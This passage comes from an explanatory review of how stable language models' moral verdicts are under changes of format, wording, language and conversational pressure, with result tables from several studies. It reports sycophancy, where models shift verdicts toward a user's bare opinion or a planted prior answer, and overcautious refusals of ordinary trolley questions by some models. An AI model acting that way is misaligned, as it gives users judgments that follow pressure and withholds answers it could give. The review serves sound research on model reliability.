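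In the everyday conflicts, the researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it. The yes-no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Suppose a chatbot says yes 40% of the time both to "Do you leave the meeting?" and to "Do you stay?" It favours leaving in 40% of its replies to the first question and 60% of its replies to the second, a 20-point gap that comes entirely from the direction of the question.

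The bias towards inaction is a separate effect. When a question offered a chance to help others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

This can be consistent, because changing which option counts as inaction changes the case itself, and in some moral theories, including Foot's, the difference between acting and refraining matters. That defence doesn't apply to the bias towards "no" when the two questions are exact opposites.

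If a trolley question is worded "Should I pull the lever?", the bias towards "no" and the bias towards inaction both push the model towards a verdict that psychologists score as deontological. If the wording is "Should I leave the lever alone?", the bias towards "no" instead pushes the model towards pulling it. A model could therefore look more or less utilitarian depending on how the researcher worded the question.

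The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained for chat had both biases. The original pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Chat training therefore seems to have introduced the biases in Llama 3.1, but the study compared only one family of models.

Huang tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas and found that a single figure for yes-no bias can be misleading. When a prompt ends with "yes or no", a model might answer no because it is biased towards the word, towards the option listed last, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these effects by reversing the question, changing the order of the answers and replacing yes and no with neutral labels.

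These effects can cancel each other out. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna's overall yes-no bias was close to zero (−0.08), but its tendency to favour either agreeing or disagreeing measured 0.42 when neutral labels removed the influence of the words. More reasoning reduced this tendency to 0.22 but barely changed the overall bias. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly eliminated the effect of option order but not the effect of the words. Reversing the question alone would not have revealed either change.

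### Subtracting the noise floor

A flip rate combines the effect of a change with the disagreement that resampling would have produced anyway. Suppose a dilemma has only two possible verdicts, and the probability of yes is p under one format and r under another. One reply from each format will differ with probability:

flip rate = p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)

Two replies under the same format differ with probability 2p(1 − p) in one case and 2r(1 − r) in the other. Subtracting the average of these two noise floors leaves:

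flip rate − average noise floor = (p − r)²

The remainder is the square of the shift in the probability of yes, so even a large shift leaves a small remainder. If a new format raised GPT-4o's share of yes on the switch case, leaving out non-answers, from 57% to 77%, the flip rate between formats would be 46%, and the noise floors would be 49% for the original format and 35% for the new one. A researcher who compared the flip rate only with the original floor would wrongly conclude that the format had no effect. Subtracting the average of the two floors, 42%, from the flip rate leaves 4 points, or 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 shift.

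For a single dilemma, it is easier to ask many times under each format and compare the shares of yes answers. The subtraction is useful for a large set of dilemmas with only a few replies each, where it gives the average squared shift.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured both flip rates and a noise floor, but for everyday conflicts rather than trolley cases. A separate model edited 2,939 forum posts in 11 ways meant to preserve the underlying conflict, and the four tested models made about 129,000 judgments of the edited posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

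| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is mostly within the noise floor, but they measure the two differently. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, while a flip means that one new reply differed from the most common verdict of those runs. Disagreement among three runs is more likely to occur by chance than a flip, so the published floor is too high for this comparison. If two verdicts compete on a post, the comparable floor is between one third and two thirds of the published one, or about 3% to 6% for all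 four models together. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own, most clearly in GPT-4.1.

The point-of-view edits are far above the floor on either scale, but they don't change only the format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly alter how much control or intent a person seems to have. Persuasion edits change the content more, because other people's opinions may count as evidence. Remarks about others' disapproval raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, and adding a sentence in which narrators defended themselves also raised it, by 1.9 points.

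Flips were most common on posts where the model's verdicts varied under resampling. Posts with a normalized entropy of about 0.05 had a predicted flip rate of 15% to 25%, compared with 35% to 55% at an entropy of 0.4. Huang found a similar pattern in sacrificial dilemmas, where reversing the question made little difference when the model strongly favoured one side but a large difference when it was nearly undecided.

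A change of format can shift a close verdict much more than a lopsided one because of how a model turns scores into probabilities. If a format adds 1 to the score of "yes" at a temperature of 1, it multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.7. That raises the probability of yes from 50% to 73% if yes and no were tied, but only from 99% to 99.6% if the model already strongly favored yes. Low flip rates on easy cases therefore call for the same caution as Madur's low repeat counts.

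### Explanation first, or instructions in a different place

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the posts unedited and changed only how they asked for the verdict. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts on 100 posts, averaged over the four models. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate block that developers use to set a chatbot's behaviour, changed 22.5%.

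The effect of moving the instructions varied widely between models. It changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although GPT-4.1 had the lowest noise floor of the four. It changed 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which could be close to that model's noise floor, since the margin of error with 100 posts is about six points. A model that gives consistent verdicts when resampled may therefore still change them when the format changes.

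On a larger sample of 1,200 edited and unedited posts, the structured prompts agreed on 67.6% of verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, was 0.55:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two figures here imply a chance agreement of about 28%.

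These results probably overstate the instability on a typical post. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of the four verdicts GPT-4.1 gave on its first run. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable. The published noise floors come from the full set, so the floor for this sample is probably higher, which would account for part of the gap.

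Longer reasoning did not remove the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample.

### Turning free-form replies into verdicts

A chatbot's users rarely ask for a one-word answer, so some researchers let the model answer in prose and classify the reply afterwards. The simplest classifier is a program that searches for fixed phrases. Oh and Demberg used one and discarded every reply that did not clearly choose a case. This removed about 20% of Llama 2 7B's replies when they repeated the original experiment. Their flip rates therefore leave out any change between a choice and a refusal.

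Another approach is to press the model for an answer when it refuses. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) used a standard follow-up message asking the model to choose one of the options. This produces a complete set of verdicts, but some come from a longer conversation than the rest and don't show that the model first refused.

People or other models can also read each reply and assign it to a category. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model sort free-form advice into five categories: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the reply gives no verdict. Two human coders independently sorted 100 replies, including extra ambiguous ones, into the same categories and agreed on 66.1% (kappa 0.57). When they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator at all, they agreed on 88.7% (kappa 0.76).

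Coding adds noise of its own, because two people can assign different verdicts to the same reply. This affects the experiment's most striking flip rate, the 55% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they replaced the standard prompt with the post alone. Some of those flips are probably coding errors, and others are non-answers, which made up 21% of the free-form replies.

However, coding errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without an instruction to judge, the models mostly offered support and practical advice.

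*SaGE* (Bonagiri et al., 2024) was an early attempt to score the consistency of prose answers to moral questions without sorting them into categories. Bonagiri and colleagues asked models differently worded versions of the same question and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The score uses more of the reply than a yes or no, but it does not directly measure whether the verdict stayed the same, because two long answers could share most of their reasoning and end with opposite advice.

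Coding free-text replies works much better when the question asks for a decision. Huang had models state in their own words what they would do in each dilemma. Two other models then classified the replies independently and agreed on 99.3% of them. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply made a choice. The two models never assigned opposite verdicts to the 22,471 replies that both classified as a choice.

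The two figures for agreement are not directly comparable. Huang's classifiers only had to identify which of two actions the model chose, if either, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva's human coders had to divide blame among people in replies that often avoided the subject. Two models might also make the same mistakes, although Huang's blind check of difficult replies found few problems with the choice recorded.

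## Rewording the dilemma

Unlike a change of format, rewording changes the text of the dilemma or the question that follows it. Some rewordings give a respondent a good reason to answer differently, so a researcher has to decide whether two wordings amount to the same question before treating a changed verdict as unreliability.

### When two wordings ask the same question

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, hold that a verdict should survive any variation that "preserves every morally relevant feature of the scenario". But moral theories disagree about which features are relevant. Whether the agent pushes the victim off the bridge or drops him through a trapdoor may matter to a deontologist but not to a utilitarian.

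A stricter test avoids this problem. Two wordings express the same question if nobody could consistently say yes to one and no to the other, whatever moral theory they hold. If somebody could, a changed verdict does not by itself show that the chatbot is unreliable.

Some substitutions, such as "autonomous vehicle" for "self-driving car", are easy to accept, but paraphrases often change more than they seem to. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of a sentence about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In the original and four of the paraphrases, one of two groups is about to die. In the other paraphrase, they are only "at risk", which is milder. Changing the moral term can also affect judgments. *Moral judgment reloaded* reviews earlier experiments in which people judged transgressions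 more severely when the question used "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it used "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

Replacing the name "Trolley Problem" with a full description is a harder case. Anyone who knows the problem has the same facts either way, which is a good argument for treating the two wordings as equivalent. But the name covers a family of cases and leaves the respondent to fill in the details. It is also associated with decades of philosophical debate, which may invite a discussion instead of a decision. Neither difference is a reason to change one's mind about the lever, so the verdict should stay the same if the respondent has the right case in mind. Pfeffer and colleagues' prompt offers a check on this condition by asking about the number of deaths.

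"Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" are not equivalent questions, because a person may think pulling the lever is permitted but not required. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, note that some deontological theories take this view, permitting a person to maximise well-being without requiring it.

The best argument for equivalence is that people often use "Should I?" loosely, to ask whether something would be all right. But there is evidence that people do separate questions of this kind. Kahane and Shackel cite an experiment with dilemmas like the footbridge case in which participants judged the act wrong in 69% of answers, which suggests that they found it permissible in about 31%. Only 8% said they would do it. "Would you?" calls for a prediction, and a squeamish person might predict that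 they could not push a man they thought they ought to push.

If I should pull the lever, then pulling it must be permissible, but the reverse doesn't follow. A respondent who says yes to "Should I?" and no to "Is it permissible?" has contradicted themselves, while one who says no to the first and yes to the second has not. Comparing the two wordings can therefore reveal unreliability, but only when the answers form the contradictory pair.

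Translation aims to preserve meaning, so there is a strong presumption that a translated dilemma is equivalent to the original. However, moral words do not always have exact counterparts, and a chatbot may infer something about the user's circumstances from the language of a question. Those circumstances could reasonably affect advice about a family quarrel, but it is hard to see how they could justify a different choice between one life and five. A good translation of a sacrificial dilemma should therefore count as the same question.

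### Four wordings on four models

Himmelreich tested three new versions of Pfeffer and colleagues' original prompt, each with a single change. Two used changes from those above: one described the case instead of naming it, and the other asked whether the act is morally permissible. The third reversed the order of the answers to "No or Yes". On 14 March 2026 he sent the original and the three new versions to four OpenAI models, 100 times each, for both trolley cases.

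The first table gives the share of yes replies in the switch case, with non-answers in brackets where they exceeded 5%.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% (69%) | 100% | 100% | 86% (14%) |
| "No or Yes" | 14% (72%) | 88% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| Case described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| "Morally permissible" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

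GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 100% when the prompt described the case is the clearest sign of unreliability here, because the description comes close to passing the equivalence test. The nine-day drift in GPT-4o's answers cannot explain the rise, since Himmelreich sent all four versions on the same day. The noise floor is also too low to explain it. Two replies to the same prompt would differ 68% of the time for the original and never for the description, an average of 34%, whereas a reply to the original and a reply to the description would differ 86% of the time.

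The rise to 99% with "permissible" does not seem to reflect the view that pulling the lever is allowed but optional. That view could in principle justify the rise, but GPT-4o also answered yes every time to "Should I?" once the prompt described the case.

The same changes had very different effects in the footbridge case. The brackets in this table show refusals by the two reasoning models where refusals were common.

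| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 7% | 2% (86%) | 5% (55%) |
| "No or Yes" | 0% | 0% | 2% (52%) | 6% (28%) |
| Case described | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% (30%) |
| "Morally permissible" | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |

GPT-4o's answer to the footbridge dilemma was no at least 97% of the time under every wording. Rewording the switch dilemma, however, could completely reverse the result, so a researcher who tested only one of the two dilemmas would have misjudged how much wording affects GPT-4o's answers.

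The reasoning models, which were steady on the switch case, changed their answers a lot on the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini stopped refusing and its share of yes answers rose from 2% to 71%. Pairwise agreement between its replies had been 75% with the original prompt, mostly because it kept refusing. With the description, agreement fell to about 59%, assuming the other 29% of replies were all no.

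Even reversing the order of the answers cut o3-mini's refusals from 86% to 52% and raised its share of "no" answers from 12% to 46%. Its share of "yes" answers stayed at 2%, so a table of "yes" answers alone would not show the change.

The footbridge results also appear contradictory. When the prompt described the case and asked "Should I push?", o3 answered yes 43% of the time. When the prompt only named the case and asked whether pushing is morally permissible, o3 answered yes 9% of the time. An act that one should do must be permissible, so the second figure ought to be at least as high as the first. o3-mini showed the same pattern, with 71% and 53%, and both gaps are too large to be chance with 100 replies per prompt. Some of the gap may come from naming the case instead of describing it, which could be tested with a prompt that describes the case and asks about permissibility.

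GPT-4o-mini rarely said that one should push, but 92% of the time it said that pushing is permissible. That could be a coherent position, although the model also answered yes to the switch question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of yes and no.

### Advisory wording, refusals and hedging

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low share of yes answers on the original switch prompt to the prompt's advisory wording. He thinks "Should I pull the lever?" triggers safety refusals and hedged replies because it asks the model to tell a user what to do. Replacing it with the question about permissibility cut non-answers from 69% to at most 1%. He concludes that the refusals and indecision had hidden a disposition to say yes.

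The advisory wording cannot be the whole cause. Himmelreich reports that the version that described the problem instead of naming it changed only the opening of the prompt and kept "Should I pull the lever?", yet GPT-4o answered yes every time. The non-answers appeared only when the prompt combined a request for advice with the bare name of the problem. o3-mini followed the same pattern on the footbridge case, refusing 86% of the original prompts but none that described the case or asked about permissibility. Chat training may have taught these models to deflect requests for a ruling on a famous puzzle, but Himmelreich's data cannot show whether it did.

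The original wording seems to have affected which answer GPT-4o chose as well as its willingness to choose. If the refusals had merely hidden a firm disposition to say yes, nearly all the replies that did choose should have been yes, but the 31 such replies were split almost evenly between yes and no. Even allowing for the small number, the underlying share of yes was probably between 28% and 63%, far below the 99% or 100% that the other wordings produced.

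### The claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian

Pfeffer and colleagues took o1-mini's higher share of yes answers as a sign that reasoning produces a "utilitarian turn". Himmelreich's results largely undermine this interpretation for the switch case. The gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappeared under two of the four wordings. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before replying, answered yes to the original prompt about as often as o1-mini had. Pfeffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini, although OpenAI had already released it when they ran their study.

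Part of the claim holds for the footbridge, where both reasoning models answered yes more often than GPT-4o under every wording. But GPT-4o-mini had the highest figure in the table, 92%. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning was associated with more robust answers on the switch and more varied ones on the footbridge.

Calling all these yes answers utilitarian is also problematic. As Kahane and Shackel argue, judging an act appropriate is compatible with both utilitarianism and its deontological opponents, because it leaves open whether the alternative is acceptable too. The same holds for a yes to "Is it morally permissible?" Himmelreich's wording removed the refusals, but it separates the two theories less well than the original question did.

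Comparing GPT-4o with o3 cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Madur made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model the same and switching its reasoning mode on. This changed the majority verdict in 1% of his 100 moral scenarios for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B.

Some of those changes must be resampling noise, since the verdicts of some configurations varied on up to 7 scenarios when Madur repeated the question. Claude's stability may only show that it hardly reasoned, since it used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per reply, against 2,639 for Qwen. Madur could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so the comparison for Gemini was only between minimal and low reasoning.

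Madur found no general shift towards utilitarianism when reasoning was turned on. The share of answers that the model itself labelled utilitarian rose from 43% to 48% for DeepSeek and from 30% to 34% for GPT-5.5, and barely changed for the other three models. None of these changes was statistically significant, and GPT-5.5's deontological share also rose. In four scenarios where all five models had agreed without reasoning, one model disagreed with the others once reasoning was on. Three of these scenarios were trolley-type dilemmas.

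### Paraphrases that rarely changed the verdict

Madur also tested rewording directly and found much more stable verdicts than Himmelreich did. He wrote two versions of each of ten scenarios, meant to be equivalent, and checked whether a model gave both the same verdict. Every model did so on at least nine of the ten pairs, with reasoning on or off. Qwen was consistent on all ten in both modes, Claude and DeepSeek on ten without reasoning and nine with it, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini on nine in both. Madur had expected paraphrases to flip a noticeable number of verdicts, and he counts that hypothesis as rejected.

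Ten pairs are too few for that conclusion. Madur's intervals extend about 20 percentage points either way. A model with a 20% chance of changing its verdict on each pair would still be consistent on nine or ten of the ten pairs about 38% of the time. Running five models in two modes does not help much, because every run used the same ten pairs.

Madur's prompt also required every reply to contain a binary judgment in a fixed data format. A model therefore could not respond to an awkward wording by discussing the problem or refusing, which is how many of GPT-4o's answers had shifted. The format also blurred the distinction between "should" and "permissible". In the switch case, the question was "Should you pull the lever, killing one to save five?", and all five models returned the verdict "permissible".

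An earlier test by Jin and colleagues used far more dilemmas. They adapted self-driving car scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment, and had each model complete a sentence stating whom the car should save. They tested five paraphrases in 14 languages on two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. In 75.9% of the samples, at least four of the five paraphrases produced the same choice. Any two paraphrases agreed 81% of the time, and kappa was 0.56.

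If a model picked one of two answers at random each time, at least four of its five answers would match in 37.5% of samples, so 75.9% is well above chance but far from perfect. Jin and colleagues add that consistency rises if only three of the five have to agree. That rise is very weak evidence of consistency, because with two possible answers at least three of any five must be the same.

These figures come closer than most to isolating the effect of wording, because Jin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes random sampling, and changed only the sentence that introduces the brake failure. Even so, the answers split more evenly than four to one in almost a quarter of the samples. Many of those samples may be scenarios that offer little basis for a choice, such as a man against a woman. The agreement figures combine these with scenarios that set more lives against fewer, so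 they don't show how stable the models were on the sacrificial dilemmas.

### The same dilemma in another language

In the main part of their study, Jin and colleagues translated 460 scenarios into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models. Every model's preferences varied with the language. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, always spared humans over animals in most languages, but gave animals more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino.

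Poor translation may explain some of this. Jin and colleagues paid online workers to rate the translations in 44 of the languages on a five-point scale. Most languages scored at least 3, meaning the text conveyed a substantial part of the original. But Amharic, Polish, Albanian and Latin averaged between 2.0 and 2.5, close to the rating for text that conveyed only a small part. Several languages, including Polish, had only one rater, so their scores don't reliably show whether the translations were good or bad.

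Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the effect of language from the effect of translation. They used everyday conflicts rather than sacrificial dilemmas, and independently varied the language of the story and the language in which the model wrote out its reasoning. In one example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

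Across nine models, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the rate of harsh verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. A bad translation cannot explain the larger effect, because a model that reasons in Chinese about an English story has read the original text. The instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, so Li and colleagues ran a further experiment to check for an effect of this role. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also reports differences between languages that translation does not explain.

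Human verdicts can also change with language. Li and colleagues note that bilinguals often give more utilitarian answers when they consider a dilemma in a foreign language. A model's verdict measured in English may not hold when a user writes in another language.

### Why the results differ so much

The obvious explanation for the difference between Himmelreich's and Madur's results is that Madur tested newer models. Himmelreich tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, while Madur's models were current in spring 2026. There seems to be no published paraphrase test on sacrificial dilemmas from the second half of 2026 that could confirm this explanation. The closest study, by Libert and colleagues in September 2026, is evidence against the idea that newer models have simply become robust to rewording.

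Libert and colleagues gave nine models three scenarios, each casting the model as an agent with a job and a single decision to make. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak and has been told to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the spill spread. The other two concern selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about data policy. None of the scenarios requires killing anyone, although the leak scenario does pit a rule against a better outcome. The researchers wrote five full paraphrases of each scenario, keeping every number and morally relevant fact the same, and collected 100 replies to each paraphrase at each of five levels of stakes.

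At one level of stakes, the share of replies in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases. GPT-5.4's largest gap was 97 points, and even the steadiest model, Mistral Large, had a gap of 46. Each figure is the largest of 15 gaps, so typical effects were smaller. Still, random variation alone would separate the highest and lowest of five paraphrases by an average of no more than about 12 points.

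Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the models that gave the same verdict on nine or ten of Madur's ten pairs. The model's generation therefore cannot explain why it looked stable in one study and extremely unstable in the other. Forced choice cannot explain the difference either, because Libert and colleagues also recorded a binary outcome, counting a decision to wait as not acting. The remaining possible explanations are the amount of text that changed and the choice of dilemma.

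In a separate experiment, Libert and colleagues tested whether changing more of the text has a larger effect. They took a published scenario in which an agent is tempted to trade on inside information, and altered one kind of detail at a time. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Changing the name of the manager, the AI system, the tools or the traded stock gave values between 0.11 and 0.16. Changing the company's name or the formatting gave 0.20 to 0.25, and rewriting the sentences gave more than 0.53. This fits the moderate results of Jin and colleagues, who reworded a single sentence. The amount of text changed is not the only factor, however, since Himmelreich replaced only a few words, "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to", but those words determine what the question is.

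The choice of dilemma matters because rewording is less likely to change a model's verdict when that verdict is firm. Four of the nine models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on the chemical leak dilemma, on a scale that combines stability under paraphrase with three other properties. A score that high is possible only if paraphrasing made almost no difference. Similarly, GPT-4o always answered no to the footbridge dilemma.

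Models may also answer consistently because they have seen the scenario before. Three models, including GPT-5, refused to trade on inside information in all 27,000 replies to altered versions of the insider-trading scenario. Libert and colleagues cannot tell whether the models have a robust objection to insider trading or had learned to recognise a published test. Madur gives a similar warning about the trolley problem, which almost certainly appears in the training data of every model he tested. A model that has memorised an answer will keep giving it after rewording for as long as it recognises the case. Stable verdicts on the switch case are therefore weak evidence that a model's verdicts would be stable on a sacrificial dilemma it has never seen.

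Stability under one kind of change does not guarantee stability under another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding it for arguing well about dilemmas drawn from classic novels. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3%, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem in 7.5% of everyday advice requests, up from 5.2%.

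## What was said earlier in the conversation

A relevant fact or a good argument earlier in the conversation can justify a new verdict, though after an argument the chatbot may only be following whichever side spoke last. When the user has merely insisted, or has asked about a different dilemma first, nothing justifies a new verdict, and any change beyond the noise floor is unreliability.

### "I think pushing is fine"

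Suppose a user writes "I think pushing is fine" and then asks about the footbridge case. The remark adds no information about the case and gives no reason for pushing. The user's opinion is some evidence on a hard question, but very weak evidence, because Awad and colleagues found that people split almost evenly over the push, so one more opinion changes little. A user's preferences can matter to advice about the user's own life, but pushing would kill somebody else.

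A researcher can measure the effect of a user's opinion by asking the same question with and without "I think pushing is wrong" before it and comparing the shares of yes answers. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) made a similar comparison on six models, varying only how certain the user sounded. It found sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, on moral judgments as well as other topics. Telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes made it more so. The paper also warns that a model could score well by ignoring everything users say, including facts that should change its answer.

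### Adding a consequence, an emotion or a personal tie

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied details that might reasonably affect a verdict. They gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which the model had to keep or break a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They had GPT-4o rewrite the dilemmas in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as "your family".

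The researchers asked about each version 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the two actions, so the effects of format should largely average out. The additions nearly always moved the models towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect. Models that initially strongly favoured keeping the rules moved about as far as the others.

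In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, support for breaking the rule also rose, by 12 points when the dilemma included a personal tie, 11 when it included an emotional description and 8 when it made the consequences explicit. The models' answers shifted in the same direction, but different details affected them most.

These shifts are not necessarily errors. Many people believe they owe more to family than to strangers, so they could consistently refuse to kill for a stranger but agree to kill for their child. A strict utilitarian would reject that distinction, but the two versions are different questions, so answering them differently does not count as unreliability.

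The other two additions are less clear-cut, because Sauter and Schirmer tried to keep the outcomes the same. Anyone who knows that killing the leader would save the hostages already knows the main benefit, and "terrified screams" are to be expected in a kidnapping. Some of the shift may therefore come from emphasis alone. The human results don't show whether that is a mistake, since emphasis may sway people too.

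### Arguments for nearby and distant views

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, including trolley problems and choices between hospital patients. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). For seven models, the researchers read the probability of each digit from the token probabilities, which can reveal a shift even when the most likely answer stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not provide token probabilities, so they estimated the probability of each digit from 20 replies at a time.

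In the first of three studies, each model received a reminder of its previous answer and a short argument for another point on the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average answer moved 46% of the way to that point when it was one or two steps away, and 12% of the way when it was four or more steps away. GPT-4o's figures were 31% and 7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a larger proportion of the way when the point was farther off, and Qwen-2.5 moved about the same proportion at every distance.

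Wang and Koch report that in 157 trials with distant views, the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to the recommended point was exactly zero. Their table, however, gives a rise of 0.002 at a distance of four steps, or about three replies in 1,400, and zero at five and six steps. These figures count only moves to the exact point that the argument supported, so a zero does not mean that the model's answers stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often moved part of the way toward that point, and the probability of its original answer fell by 0.35 at four steps and 0.26 at five.

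The distance effect is also hard to separate from the strength of the model's original view. An opposing position can be one or two steps away only if the original answer was near the middle of the scale, so a model that answered 7 has no nearby opposing position. The study therefore tested nearby arguments mostly on weak preferences, which are easier to shift in any case. When Wang and Koch adjusted for the extremity of the original answer in a separate analysis, the effect of distance remained negative in seven of the eight models but was statistically significant in only five.

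A changed answer is not necessarily unreliable here, because these prompts contained arguments. Still, a weak argument for a nearby view should have less effect than a strong argument for a distant one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the arguments without knowing how distant the views were, and adjusting for those ratings barely changed the results. So the models' answers seem to have depended partly on distance itself, which is not a measure of how good an argument is.

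The researchers also checked whether rewording the dilemmas changed the original answers, by having five models answer 16 of them in the original wording and two new wordings of each. The most likely answer was the same under all three wordings for 50% of the dilemmas with GPT-5.4-mini, 63% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75% with GPT-4o. Many of the changes were small, and the models ranked the dilemmas in much the same order each time. Still, the "previous answer" from which Wang and Koch measured distance depended partly on the wording.

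Three of four models showed no significant distance effect on 17 factual questions, and Qwen-3.7-Max's answers did not change at all. Wang and Koch conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment. However, the comparison is uneven because they kept only factual questions that all four models already answered correctly with a probability of at least 70%, but did not select the moral dilemmas for confidence. The models might have shown the same pattern on factual questions they were as unsure about as the dilemmas.

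### The model's own answer, the user's and other chatbots'

In the second study, Wang and Koch removed the argument and stated only that somebody had previously chosen a particular point on the scale, always one that the model had not preferred. The prompt attributed this choice to the model ("your previous answer"), to the user or to another AI assistant. The table shows how often the planted answer became more likely than the model's original one.

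| Model | Attributed to the model | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

The middle column comes closest to "I think pushing is fine". A number without a reason adds no fact or argument, so these changes show unreliability, although some may be only one step on the scale. The newer models changed their answers much less often than GPT-4o, but a single added line still changed some of them. When the prompt instead said to consider a given position and "evaluate it carefully", GPT-5.4 adopted that position 85% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 54% of the time. They may have interpreted the line as a request to defend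 the position.

Wang and Koch also tested whether models that had adopted a planted answer would return to their original view when given an argument for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still favoured the planted answer in 47% of these cases, and GPT-4o in 26%.

The third study put a model in a discussion with three copies of itself that had been assigned positions. For the five more capable models, the probability of the original answer fell below 50% in 7% of trials when one copy supported that answer, and in 42% when all three opposed it. For the two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the figures were 69% and 92%.

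Wang and Koch see this as evidence that a single ally helps the stronger models resist group pressure. But every participant gave reasons, so replacing the ally with another opponent changed both the arguments and the number of participants on each side. Showing the same arguments with different headcounts would separate their effects.

### Disagreement and "Are you sure?"

Users often challenge a chatbot after it has answered. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models on 240 short accounts of everyday behaviour, such as pouring water on an open wound to clean it. None of the tests used a standard sacrificial dilemma. The model judged the behaviour wrong or acceptable, the user replied with one sentence, and the model gave a final answer. The researchers also ran a matched control that removed only the user's sentence, and they subtracted the rate at which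 models changed their verdicts in the control from the results.

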